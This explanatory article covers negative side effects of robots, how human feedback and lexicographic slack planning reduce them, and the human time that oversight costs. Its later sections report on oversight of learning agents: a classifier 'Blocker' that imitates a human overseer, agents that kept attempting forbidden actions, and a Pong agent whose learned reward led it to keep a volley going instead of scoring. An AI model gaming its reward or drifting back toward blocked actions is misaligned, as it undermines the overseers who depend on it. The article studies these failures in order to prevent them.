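# Human feedback for safer robot learning: its cost, its dependence on state representation, and the alternative of changing the environment

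## Why does a robot that does its task correctly still cause harm?

In robotics and artificial intelligence, a negative side effect is an undesired effect of a robot's actions that the robot's model of its surroundings leaves out. While completing its assigned task, the robot breaks or dirties something its designers never described to it. Much of the research on this problem is about how the people around a robot can reduce the damage once it is already working in a home or on a public road.

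Real cases of such harm tend to be mundane. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) collect several from the press in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. Another, in South Korea, treated the hair of a woman asleep on the floor as dust and locked onto it. In their view, these machines were doing their jobs, perhaps optimally, given the information they had.

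### A box, a goal and a rug

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives a simpler example, in which a robot must push a box to another place as quickly as possible. The shortest route crosses a rug, and the box dirties it. The robot's model contains everything that matters for moving the box quickly, but nothing about what a box does to a rug.

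To see why the robot takes that route, one has to look at how it plans. Researchers usually write the problem down as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has four main parts:

- **States** are the situations the robot can be in. In one version of the example a state has the form (x, y, b), where x and y give the robot's position on a 15 × 15 grid and b records whether it is pushing the box. That makes 450 combinations.
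- **Actions** are what the robot can do in a state, such as moving to the next cell.
- **The transition function**, T(s, a, s′), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In some of the experiments a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and the robot slides to the right with probability 0.1.
- **The reward**, R(s, a), is a number for taking action a in state s. Here every action costs one unit of time, so the reward is always −1.

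"Markov" means the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. The value of a policy from a given state is the total reward the robot can expect if it follows that policy to the end:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′), summed over all possible next states s′.

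Many versions also multiply the future term by a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

Suppose the straight route over the rug takes ten moves, the route around it takes twelve, and the robot never slips. The routes are worth −10 and −12, so the robot crosses the rug. To save even one move, it would drag the box over the rug or a wedding dress, because neither object appears in R. A better planning algorithm would only find the route over the rug more reliably.

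The features that make up a state are the robot's state representation, which it uses to distinguish one situation from another. The features (x, y, b) do not include the type of floor. In another version of the example, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein add a fourth feature, c, for the surface under the robot. This alone does not protect the rug, because the reward still counts only time. Their 2020 overview gives a similar example, in which a robot that scratches a wall may observe the scratch but have no information that scratches are bad. So a robot's model can lack a penalty for the harm, the feature that separates a harmful push from a harmless one, or both. The robot is much harder for a person to correct if both are missing.

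### What counts as a negative side effect

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, define negative side effects as "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects" of a robot's actions on its environment. "Immediate" excludes slow damage, such as a floor that wears thin over years of traffic. "Undesired" means that someone must object to the effect. "Unmodeled" excludes harm that the designers knew about and accounted for. If they had penalized dirtying rugs and crossing one still scored better than going around, the dirty rug would be the result of a trade-off they had chosen.

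Saisubramanian and colleagues define side effects more formally in the 2022 study. A trajectory ζ is one possible sequence of the robot's states and actions in the room. The function N(ζ, E) gives the probability that the side effect occurs when the robot follows ζ in environment E. The robot does not have this function. The study defines the penalty for the side effect separately, and the penalty depends on the trajectory, the environment and the user's tolerance.

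Harm in that function depends on the environment, E, as well as on the robot's behavior. The same ten moves in a straight line dirty a rug in one room and cause no harm in a room with a bare floor. In principle, a person can therefore reduce harm by changing either the robot's behavior or the room.

#### Avoidable and unavoidable

A side effect is avoidable if some policy completes the task in the current environment without causing it. If there is bare floor around the rug, the robot can avoid dirtying the rug by taking the twelve-move route. If the rug covers the entire floor, the dirt is unavoidable because every route for delivering the box crosses the rug.

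A car that splashes pedestrians by driving through puddles causes an avoidable side effect if a dry street leads to the same place. In their overview, Saisubramanian and colleagues call the side effect unavoidable if every road to the destination has puddles. In the 2022 study's driving simulation, however, the side effect is always avoidable because the car can drive through puddles slowly. Whether a side effect is avoidable therefore depends on the actions available to the robot as well as on the roads.

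The definition also leaves out how much worse the robot must do its task to avoid a side effect. If the clean route took ten times as long, many people would accept some dirt on the rug. The amount of task performance a user will give up to reduce side effects is called slack. With no slack, even an avoidable side effect may remain.

#### Single actions and whole trajectories

Pushing the box onto the rug causes harm immediately, through one action in one state. Researchers call this a Markovian side effect. Another example is a car driving fast through a puddle right next to a pedestrian.

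Other harm is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the whole trajectory. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues use the puddle example again in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, where a passenger may tolerate an occasional splash but not constant splashing. In one version, driving fast through puddles with nobody nearby counts as a mild side effect only if it takes up more than 25% of the trajectory.

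*Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (Low, Kumar and Sanner, 2023) gives the example of a heating controller for a set of connected rooms. Its designer asked for temperatures between 20°C and 23.5°C, ideally about 21.75°C. The designer did not know that one room holds servers and should stay below 21°C. A single time step above that limit does no harm, but two or three in a row are a mild side effect, and four or more are a severe one. The ideal temperature is above the servers' limit, so the better the controller does its job, the longer the servers overheat.

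A fixed penalty per action cannot express this kind of harm. One warm step is harmless, so its penalty has to be zero, but then ten warm steps in a row also get a total penalty of zero, even though together they cause harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method of learning from feedback, which assigns a penalty to each state-action pair, cannot handle penalties that are not a sum of penalties for individual pairs.

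Adding a feature that counts consecutive warm steps would give the controller a memory. The harm would then depend only on the present state and action, so it would be Markovian again. The same splash or warm room can therefore be Markovian under one state representation and non-Markovian under another. But a counter that runs from 0 to 4 multiplies the number of possible states by five, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that such expansions can make the robot's main planning problem intractable. Low and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that nobody knows which counter to add before the harm shows up.

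### Why designers cannot list every side effect

Designers cannot list in advance everything a robot might harm. They can write the rug into the model before the robot leaves the factory, as they do for other harms they foresee, and according to the 2020 overview, developers could catch some side effects before release. But nobody can write down every condition on which an action's success depends, which AI researchers have long called the qualification problem, or everything the action will change, which they call the ramification problem. More detailed models also take more computation to solve, which gives designers a reason to leave out whatever looks unrelated to the task.

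Conditions also differ from place to place. According to the overview, the problem of vacuum cleaners and hair appeared only once the machines were used in Asia. Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped in front of seagulls that would not move, a problem their designers could not easily have foreseen. The objective was sound, but the cars lacked the information that a vehicle can edge forward to startle the birds. Engineers later added it.

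Even a designer who had seen every house and street would not know how much each owner minds a robot's side effects. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, surveyed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed 180 valid responses for each of two settings. About 77% were willing to tolerate a household robot with side effects such as spraying water on the wall while cleaning the floor. For a self-driving car, about 88% would accept a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57% would accept hard braking at stop signs. On a tolerance scale from 1 to 5, the averages were 3.06 for the household robot and 3.17 for the car.

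Respondents answered questions about imagined robots, and the researchers invited only people over 30 to the main survey, so the exact percentages are weak evidence, but the disagreement is harder to dismiss. Opinion on hard braking split 57 to 43, so any penalty a manufacturer fixed in advance would be wrong for a large minority of customers.

### How bad is the harm in question?

Most of the evidence concerns a limited kind of harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their 2022 study to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. They assume that the harm always follows from certain actions in certain states and never stops the robot from finishing its task. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also exclude safety-critical harm.

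The restriction shapes the methods in both studies, which put the task first and reduce side effects only as far as the user's slack allows. That priority is reasonable when the harm is to a rug, but it would be terrible for a self-driving car that fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals. The overview gives this failure as an example of a safety-critical side effect, and according to the 2022 study, the order of priorities may have to change in such cases. When harm is this severe, developers usually redesign the system and test it extensively before returning it to service.

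Milder side effects are worth studying because they are probably common. The overview conjectures that many side effects are serious enough to need attention but not serious enough to take a product off the market. Even people who tolerate them may lose trust in the system. In the same survey, 34% of respondents for the household robot and 43% for the car said their trust might suffer if the side effects continued. However, findings about dirty rugs and wet pedestrians do not apply to machines that could seriously injure someone.

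### Two ways for people to help

If designers cannot foresee the harm, the people who live and work with the robot are often the first to notice it. They can give the robot feedback or change its environment.

Telling the robot means giving it feedback. A query is the robot's request for an answer, such as whether it may push the box from this cell onto the next. A label is one piece of feedback, such as approval of that action in that state. Labels can take other forms: a person may correct the robot, demonstrate a safe action or pick the safer of two options, and Anand and Saisubramanian also include the direction of the person's gaze. From the labels the robot learns a penalty function, which estimates how bad the side effect of each action is in each state, and then it plans again with that penalty included. Every label takes somebody's time or attention. If the robot has four possible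 moves in each of the 450 states above, there are 1,800 pairs of state and action to ask about, and few owners will answer that many questions. Researchers are therefore interested in sample efficiency, which is how much the robot's behaviour improves for a given number of labels or trials.

Changing the room can be as simple as taking up the rug or covering it with a protective sheet, so that the robot can follow the same route without dirtying the rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use the term environment shaping for modest changes to the surroundings that make a robot's actions less harmful. They took the idea partly from industry, where Amazon had rearranged its warehouses, covered skylights to cut glare and redirected air-conditioning units to help its robots do their task. Environment shaping is meant to reduce side effects instead. The robot does not have to learn anything about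 them, and a protective sheet works even when the rug covers the whole floor, where feedback could not help because every route crosses the rug. But somebody has to notice what the robot is doing and have enough control over the place to change it. A householder has that control over a rug but not over potholes in a public road, which only whoever maintains the road can repair.

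## How does human feedback become safer behaviour?

Suppose the owner leaves the rug where it is and tries to teach the robot to go round it. Saisubramanian and colleagues divide the teaching into three steps. The robot collects labels from the owner, fits a penalty function that extends them to situations the owner never judged, and replans its route, prioritising the task first and avoiding penalties second.

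The penalty is added as a second reward function, leaving the robot's original model of how to move boxes unchanged. This helps keep deployed robots in service, because rewriting the original reward function could introduce new risks and would require extensive retesting.

### What each label records and hides

The study compares four forms of human feedback with the robot's own exploration. All of them become numbers attached to single actions in single states. In the table, k is a fixed penalty, set to the largest penalty in the problem.

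| Format | What happens | What the robot records |
|---|---|---|
| Random query | The robot picks a state and an action at random, and the person gives the exact penalty | That penalty |
| Approval | The robot picks a state and an action at random, and the person approves or disapproves | 0 for approval, k for disapproval |
| Correction | The person watches the robot work, stops it at a harmful action and names a better one | 0 for the named action, k for every other action in that state, and 0 for any action the person lets pass |
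| Demonstration | The person performs the whole task a few times | 0 where the robot would have done the same, k where it would have done something else |
| Exploration | The robot tries actions and receives the penalty for each | That penalty |

With enough random queries, the robot would recover the true penalty function. But few people could say whether pushing a box across a particular cell deserves a penalty of 5 or 7, and the researchers treat this format as an ideal case.

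Approval is easier for a person to give, but it loses information about how severe the harm is. In the study's strict version, the person disapproves of every harmful action, while in the lenient version they object only to severe harm. Suppose a robot can reach its goal only by dragging a box over three cells of delicate rug, with a true penalty of 10 each, or four cells of ordinary carpet, at 5 each. Ignoring the discount, the penalties total 30 and 20, so the carpet is better. A robot trained by strict approval has recorded 10 for all seven cells, so it compares 30 with 40 and chooses the rug. Lenient approval gets this right because the carpet counts as 0, but a robot trained that way will also cross the carpet when there is bare floor next to it. In both versions, the person has to judge an action without seeing what the robot was trying to do.

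A single correction gives the robot information about several actions. In the study's driving simulation, the car has eight actions, made up of four directions at two speeds. When the supervisor stops the car and names the action it should take instead, the car records a penalty for the other seven. Some of those penalties will be wrong, since more than one action is often harmless. When the supervisor lets an action pass, the car records a penalty of zero, which is only reliable if the supervisor never looks away.

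Demonstrations do not require constant watching, and people find them easier to give than corrections. The robot compares the person's actions with its own policy instead of copying them, and treats each difference as evidence that its own action was harmful. This goes wrong when the robot needs to learn to avoid a rug. A careful demonstrator never steps on the rug, so none of the labels comes from a rug cell. The differences all occur on bare floor, where the person turned and the robot would have gone straight. Even if the person turned left for no particular reason, the robot learns that going straight was harmful.

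In exploration, the robot either follows its existing policy or tries a random action. The study used random actions 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. Because a car exploring on a real street would splash pedestrians, the researchers had it explore in a simulator that returned the penalties. This saves the supervisor's time, but someone must first write the harm into the simulator, and a designer who can do that could presumably have written it into the robot's model. Exploration is therefore a weak way to address harm that nobody foresaw.

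### From labels to a penalty function

Saisubramanian and colleagues extend the labels to new cases with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases by a series of simple questions about their features. The researchers chose the forest's settings by three-fold cross-validation. They trained the forest on two-thirds of the labels, tested it on the remaining third, repeated this with each third as the test set, and kept the settings with the smallest mean squared error. They say that any regression method would work.

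The choice of features probably matters more than the choice of method. For box-pushing, the forest used only whether the robot is pushing the box and which of three surface types it is on, which gives six combinations. For driving, it used the car's speed, whether there is a puddle and whether a pedestrian is nearby, which gives eight. Neither forest used position, so a label from one corner of the room applies to every cell with the same surface, and the robot can avoid a patch of rug that nobody has labelled.

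This makes the learning problem small, but it also means that whoever chose the features already knew what caused the harm. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, explicitly assume that the side effect correlates with features the robot already has. Without such features, the robot learns much less from the same feedback.

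### Task first, penalty second

The robot now has a reward for the task and a penalty for the harm. One way to combine them is a weighted sum, but time and cleaning costs have different units, so the owner would have to decide how many seconds of delivery time a clean rug is worth. A poor choice of weight could ruin either objective.

The 2022 study instead uses a lexicographic ordering, in which the robot ranks policies by how well they do the task and uses the penalty only to choose among those that do it equally well. In the rug example, the penalty has no effect because the straight route is strictly faster than the detour.

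*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) loosens the ordering of objectives by adding slack, a limited amount δ of the first objective that the planner may give up to improve the second. Its example is a semi-autonomous car whose driver wants to arrive soon and also to spend little effort on manual driving. People can often state such a limit in ordinary language. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of someone who has to arrive "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could".

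One objection to the whole approach, raised in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), is that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the objectives cannot be traded off, which may be less common in practice. Most owners would trade a few seconds for a clean rug. Slack lets them do so up to a cap, but below the cap the robot does not weigh delay against harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot that can avoid all harm with a slack of 50% of the task's value, while a slack of 25% would leave an expected penalty of three. Given the larger slack, the robot uses all of it, even if the owner would think avoiding that penalty hardly worth the extra delay.

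#### Calculating the slack

An owner may not know what slack to ask for, so the study gives an algorithm that finds the smallest slack with which the robot can avoid the harm entirely:

1. Find the best policy for the task alone, and its expected reward from the starting state.
2. Disable every action that causes the side effect, in each state where it does so.
3. Find the best policy that uses only the remaining actions.
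4. Take the difference between the two expected rewards. That difference is the slack.

If no policy can reach the goal after step 2, the side effect is unavoidable and the algorithm returns an infinite slack. The owner then has to choose a finite one. The owner can also override the calculated slack if it is more than they will tolerate.

Take a room where the straight route over the rug is 20 moves long and the way round it is 24. Every move costs 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.95, so n moves cost

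1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ = 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ).

The straight route costs 12.83 and the detour costs 14.16, so the slack is 1.33.

Because of the discount, a given percentage of slack allows a larger percentage increase in moves. The detour takes 20% more moves but changes the discounted total by only about 10% (1.33 out of 12.83). An owner who agreed to a slack of 15%, expecting to wait at most 15% longer, could get a route of 26 moves, which is 30% longer.

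The algorithm must also be told which actions are harmful. The proof that it finds the minimum assumes this information is correct, but a robot that has learned from labels has only its penalty function to identify harmful actions. If that function misses one, the robot leaves the action enabled in step 2 and may calculate too small a slack.

### Does the detour survive the planner?

A slack of 1.33 exactly equals the extra cost of going round the rug, so whether the robot takes that route depends on how the planner enforces the limit.

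The lexicographic planner of Wray and colleagues does this one choice at a time. Let Q₁(s, a) be the total task reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then does the task as well as possible. The planner keeps an action for the second objective only if

max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ,

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in that state. In the example, (1 − γ)δ is 0.05 × 1.33, or about 0.07. At any single choice, the robot may give up 0.07 and no more.

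The detour consists of two steps sideways, a walk past the rug and two steps back. The first step sideways leaves the robot 21 moves from the goal instead of 20, so it will need at least 22 moves in total. That raises the cost from 12.83 to 13.53. This loss of 0.70 is ten times the limit, so the planner removes the action and the robot drags the box across the rug.

The second step sideways would have lost another 0.66, or 0.63 after one step's discount, bringing the total with the first step's 0.70 to 1.33. The rest of the detour loses nothing more, because every later move is on a shortest route from the robot's position. The detour's total loss therefore exactly equals the total allowance, but all of it comes from two choices, while the rule allows only a small part of the total at each choice.

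The rule is so strict because it guards against the worst case, a robot that loses as much as the rule allows at every step, forever. If that loss is η per step, the discounted losses add up to η + γη + γ²η + …, which is η/(1 − γ). Setting η to (1 − γ)δ makes this sum δ, so no robot that follows the rule can have a total discounted loss above δ. But a robot that makes two high-loss choices and then behaves perfectly is far from this worst case.

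Changing the room's length does not help. On a grid where every move carries a penalty of 1 and the robot never slips, the first step away from a goal n moves off loses (1 + γ)γⁿ. If the slack comes from the algorithm above, the rule's limit is always below γⁿ, however long the detour, so no detour of this kind passes. To allow this one, the owner would have to raise the slack to about 14. The total penalty for wandering forever is only 7.17 more than for the straight route, so a slack of 14 would no longer guarantee that the box arrives.

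Wray and colleagues call their bound a worst-case guarantee and say that users can relax it in practice. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* cites an earlier claim that a planner that ignores the bound loses the guarantee but may still be useful. The 2022 study states the same per-choice rule and reports solving its problems with a lexicographic variant of LAO*, a search algorithm. Its robots avoided more harm when they had more slack, so the solver presumably applied the limit more loosely than the stated rule.

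#### One limit for the whole route

Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, argue that per-choice limits "overconstrain" the available actions, and that the resulting policies can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. Their alternative applies the slack once, to the total expected cost from the starting state. The robot minimizes the penalty subject to

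V₁(s₀) − V₁*(s₀) ≤ δ,

where V₁(s₀) is the expected task cost of the policy it is considering and V₁*(s₀) is the lowest possible one. Under this rule the detour costs 1.33, the allowance is 1.33, and the rug stays clean.

The researchers compared the two approaches in simulation. In a search-and-rescue problem, the planner with per-choice limits switched abruptly between behaviours as they changed the limit, while the planner with a total limit balanced time against fuel more gradually. On one racetrack map, the per-choice planner failed to give up any time to improve on the other objectives. This had little practical effect, since the two planners' scores on those objectives did not differ significantly.

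Because the limit applies to the total, the best policy may involve chance. If the robot has about 0.67 of slack, half of what it needs to take the detour every time, it can toss a coin and take the detour on heads. On average it stays within the limit, and it dirties the rug half as often. An owner might find such a robot hard to understand. However, the best policy without coin tosses is much harder to compute. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

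However the planner enforces the limit, the task still comes first. If the harm must not happen at all, the planner can put avoiding it ahead of the task. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed methods for agents to learn by trial and error to follow such priorities, and used them to impose safety constraints.

### How well did the formats work?

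Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the feedback method in two simulated worlds, each a 15 × 15 grid with five different layouts. In the first, a robot pushes a box over surfaces that carry a penalty of 10, 5 or nothing. In the second, each fast move counts 1 against a car and each slow move counts 2. Driving fast through a puddle carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. They averaged results over 100 trials of planning and execution, and compared the trained robots with one given every penalty in advance and one that did no learning.

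An "oracle" that knew the true penalties supplied all the labels in place of people, without fatigue, errors or contradictions. The researchers acknowledge that real people are slow to respond and may give inaccurate feedback. Their results are best read as showing how well each feedback format performs with a perfect teacher.

#### When the robot could avoid the harm

Corrections needed the fewest labels, which is consistent with how much the robot infers from each one, but this count excludes the time a supervisor spends watching. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced harm within 500 labels. Strict approval did well despite not recording severity, because a robot that can avoid all harm doesn't need to rank it. As expected, lenient approval left some mild harm in place, since its labels don't record mild harm.

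Demonstrations were the weakest feedback format. They were better than no feedback, but adding more did not reliably help. The researchers attribute this to the shortage of examples of harmful actions and the lack of information about states the demonstrator never visited. They also note that the demonstrated route may exceed the robot's slack, for example when a person takes a longer way round the room than the robot is allowed to take.

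All three exploring robots learned to avoid the harm within a reasonable number of episodes. Acting randomly 90% of the time gave much the same result as doing so 10% of the time.

The study also tested a robot that used a weighted sum, a method adapted from earlier research on side effects. It did badly with a penalty model learned from random queries, however many labels it had, but with a perfect penalty model it sometimes matched the robot that knew everything. This is limited evidence against weighted sums, because the researchers had to modify the earlier method to fit their problem and reported results for only one weight, the one that had worked best in training.

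The slack was then reduced to between 40% and 100% of the calculated value. The harm tended to fall as the slack rose, and the cost of the task hardly changed. Avoiding the harm in these grids added little to that cost, since the calculated slack was typically within 15% of it. A building where the route that avoids harm is three times as long would be a much harder test.

#### When some harm was unavoidable

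The researchers also built box-pushing layouts in which no route over clean floor reached the goal. The algorithm gives no finite slack for these layouts, so the researchers set the slack to 15% of the cost of the task. They could not run this test for driving, because the car can always slow down.

Most formats performed about as well as before, but strict approval got worse and demonstrations, previously the weakest format, caught up with the others. Strict approval got worse for the same reason as in the carpet example. The robot had to choose the lesser harm, but its labels did not distinguish between degrees of harm. The study does not explain why demonstrations improved, but it is probably because the demonstrator now had to cross a dirty surface too, so the demonstrations included the states that mattered and showed which surface the demonstrator chose.

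So the best format depends on whether the robot can avoid the harm, which the owner may not know when the teaching starts.

#### Where the labels come from

Learning methods such as random forests generally work best when the training examples are independent. Random queries and approval provide nearly independent examples, because the robot picks cases at random from all possible states. Corrections, demonstrations and exploration all follow a path through the room, so consecutive labels come from neighbouring states. Corrections and demonstrations also add bias, because they treat every action except the person's choice as unacceptable.

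Saisubramanian and colleagues plotted where the labels fell in the driving world to see how much the sources differed. They used 7,000 queries for human feedback and 100 episodes for exploration. The random formats covered the largest area, and the researchers attribute their good performance to this. Exploration covered the smallest. It probably stayed close to the car's original route, which would explain why the three versions performed so similarly.

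Yet exploration still worked well. A robot often has to pass through the states near the original route to do its task, so harm elsewhere matters less. It must also have helped that the forest ignored position and so treated all puddles alike. If penalties did vary from place to place, a robot would have less reason to trust a detour through a part of the room where it had no labels.

### Comparisons and other kinds of feedback

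These formats are a small part of what people can tell a robot. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and sorted feedback partly by what the person intends. People evaluate behaviour by approving of it, rating it or comparing it with something else. They instruct the robot through corrections and demonstrations. They describe what they want, for example with a rule about mops and carpets. They also give signals without meaning to, such as a glance or a grimace while the robot cleans the furniture badly.

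The most common format for human feedback in current research is the preference comparison, in which a person looks at two examples of behaviour and picks the better one. It so dominates the training of language models that, according to Metz and colleagues, many people use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean learning from preferences. Comparisons are easy for people to make, and they can cover a whole run instead of one action.

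For side effects, though, a comparison does not show how harmful each behaviour was. If the owner watches two deliveries and prefers the second, the robot learns only that the second was better, not by how much or whether either was acceptable. Perhaps both dragged the box over the rug and the second crossed fewer cells. The slack algorithm has to disable every harmful action, so it requires the point where harm starts, which comparisons alone do not provide. The 2022 study did not test comparisons.

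Metz and colleagues also separate feedback that people volunteer from answers to a robot's questions. A robot that asks questions can choose which situations get labelled. When people volunteer feedback, they choose the moments, and the robot cannot assume these are typical. For example, an owner who shouts only when the white rug is in danger gives accurate labels, but those labels are a very unrepresentative sample of what happens in the house.

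A robot can learn from more than one type of feedback. Anand and Saisubramanian argue that using only one limits efficiency, and their robot switches between types as it learns.

Some recent work uses the same formats to learn which priorities a robot should follow, rather than a penalty. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) note that the right order of priorities often depends on context. For example, a car should put pedestrians first in a busy urban area and travel time first on a motorway. Their system uses a few expert demonstrations to infer which of several known contexts applies in each state, and so which order of priorities to follow there.

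It then computes a separate policy for each context and joins them. The joined policy can send a robot in circles if the policy for one area directs it into a second area and the policy there directs it back. To find such loops, the system checks whether the robot has any chance of reaching the goal from each state. It repairs the policies for the least important contexts first and moves on to more important ones only if the loop remains. Rustagi and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a mobile robot. The demonstrations here have to convey less than in the rug example, because the model already contains the objectives and the expert only has to show which one comes first.

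## Why is human feedback expensive?

The perfect teacher in those experiments answered every question instantly and never got tired. A real owner has to find the time, and the total comes to roughly

human time = (labels × seconds per label) + watching + practice + retesting.

Human feedback takes more time than the labelling itself. If the robot learns only when its owner intervenes, the owner has to watch it between labels. The owner may also need practice before their labels are useful, and the robot needs retesting after its behaviour changes.

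The first term, labeling time, is the easiest to work out. In experiments by Saisubramanian and colleagues, 500 labels greatly reduced harm, and the largest budget was 7,000. If each label takes five seconds, 500 take 42 minutes and 7,000 take 9.7 hours, which is more than a full working day. Most owners would probably accept 42 minutes of labeling once, but they would be less willing to repeat it for every new kind of harm.

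### Seconds per label

A person probably takes about five seconds to answer an easy question, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar time. The researchers wanted to make human feedback practical for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Such systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for anyone to watch and score in full.

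Their solution was to train a second model to predict what the person would say, and to let that model hand out the rewards. The person compares pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. The model gives every moment of a clip a predicted reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

A lead of 1 in total reward gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the person's answers as well as possible. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

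Most of the raters were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They took three to five seconds per comparison on average. On eight simulated robot tasks, a system trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with more mixed results. People spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task and judged less than 1% of what the system did. At the US minimum wage, five hours of rating cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns.

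That conclusion is much less convincing for a robot in a house. In a simulator, no one has to be present for the other 99% of the experience, but a real robot may need someone to put the box back after every delivery. The researchers also had to collect labels throughout training, which took about a day for the Atari games. When they collected all the labels at the start, one system learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score them, and kept the same volley going indefinitely.

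Simpler questions do not always save time. Raters took a while to understand very short clips, and the robot learned much less from each answer about a single frame. Asking for approval is similar to asking about a single frame, so five seconds may be too low an estimate for it.

### Watching for rare mistakes

A supervisor can spend far more time watching for mistakes than correcting them. Suppose a self-driving car splashes a pedestrian once in every 20 hours of driving and needs ten corrections to learn not to. At five seconds each, the corrections take 50 seconds, but the supervisor has to watch 200 hours of driving to give them.

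Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, worked out this cost for a system that was supposed to learn without making a single catastrophic mistake. They used three Atari games and declared certain outcomes catastrophic:

- In Pong, the player's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot their own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the player must not lose a life on the first level.

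Two of the researchers took turns as overseer, with the game slowed down so that they could react. The overseer could replace an unsafe action with a safe one before it took effect, and the system then received a penalty for the attempt. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. The Blocker replaced the overseer for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at full speed. Because a missed catastrophe was worse than a false alarm, the researchers set the Blocker to block doubtful actions.

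In Pong and Space Invaders, the systems learned to play well under oversight without causing any catastrophes, compared with more than ten thousand in each game without oversight. In Road Runner, the Blocker cut deaths 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but did not eliminate them.

#### Why the cost grows

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to learn from. For Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. Only a minute and a half of that went on the catastrophes themselves.

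The value of ρ was so low because the untrained system kept steering into the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to stay out, after 200,000 frames, ρ rose to around 100,000. With a system that had already learned to avoid the zone, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or about 333 eight-hour shifts. Faster judgements would not help much, because people need at least about a tenth of a second per observation.

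A safer robot can require more human supervision. The researchers note that a system that learns faster may even increase the human time needed, because it stops making the mistakes that the Blocker needs as examples. They also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a system might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall off. Watching those frames would take a person at least a year.

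If a robot drags its box over the rug on every delivery, its owner sees the problem within minutes. Harm that happens once a month takes much longer to observe, which makes feedback on it more expensive to collect.

#### Can the overseer ever leave?

When Saunders and colleagues trained a system with the penalty but without the Blocker, catastrophes became rarer but never stopped. In Pong, a system that had mastered the game still attempted a catastrophe about once every 100 episodes. The rate fell to a quarter of that when the researchers switched off further learning, which suggests that the system was gradually forgetting how bad the forbidden zone was and having to relearn it. A robot that keeps learning on the job may therefore always need some kind of overseer.

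At least people do not have to repeat those hours of work for each new system. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by systems it had not been trained on, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

### Hours of work on real robot arms

Reinforcement learning on real machines has become much quicker since 2017. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a system called HIL-SERL to train robot arms to assemble computer parts and furniture. An operator watches the arm practise and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to do something it cannot recover from. The robot learns from these takeovers and from its own attempts.

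The robot arm took one hour of training to learn to fit a solid-state drive, and two and a half hours to learn to pick up a USB cable and plug it in. Training took 6.25 hours in total for the four steps of the motherboard task and 4.75 hours for the three steps of assembling an IKEA shelf. After training, the arm had a 100% success rate on all seven steps, while robots that only imitated people, using the same amount of human data, had success rates between 26% and 95%.

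The operator supervises throughout, so these training hours are roughly hours of human work too. Before training starts, the operator records about 1,200 examples of success and failure so that a classifier can detect when the task is done, which takes around five minutes, and then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. For some tasks, the operator also puts the parts back by hand after each attempt.

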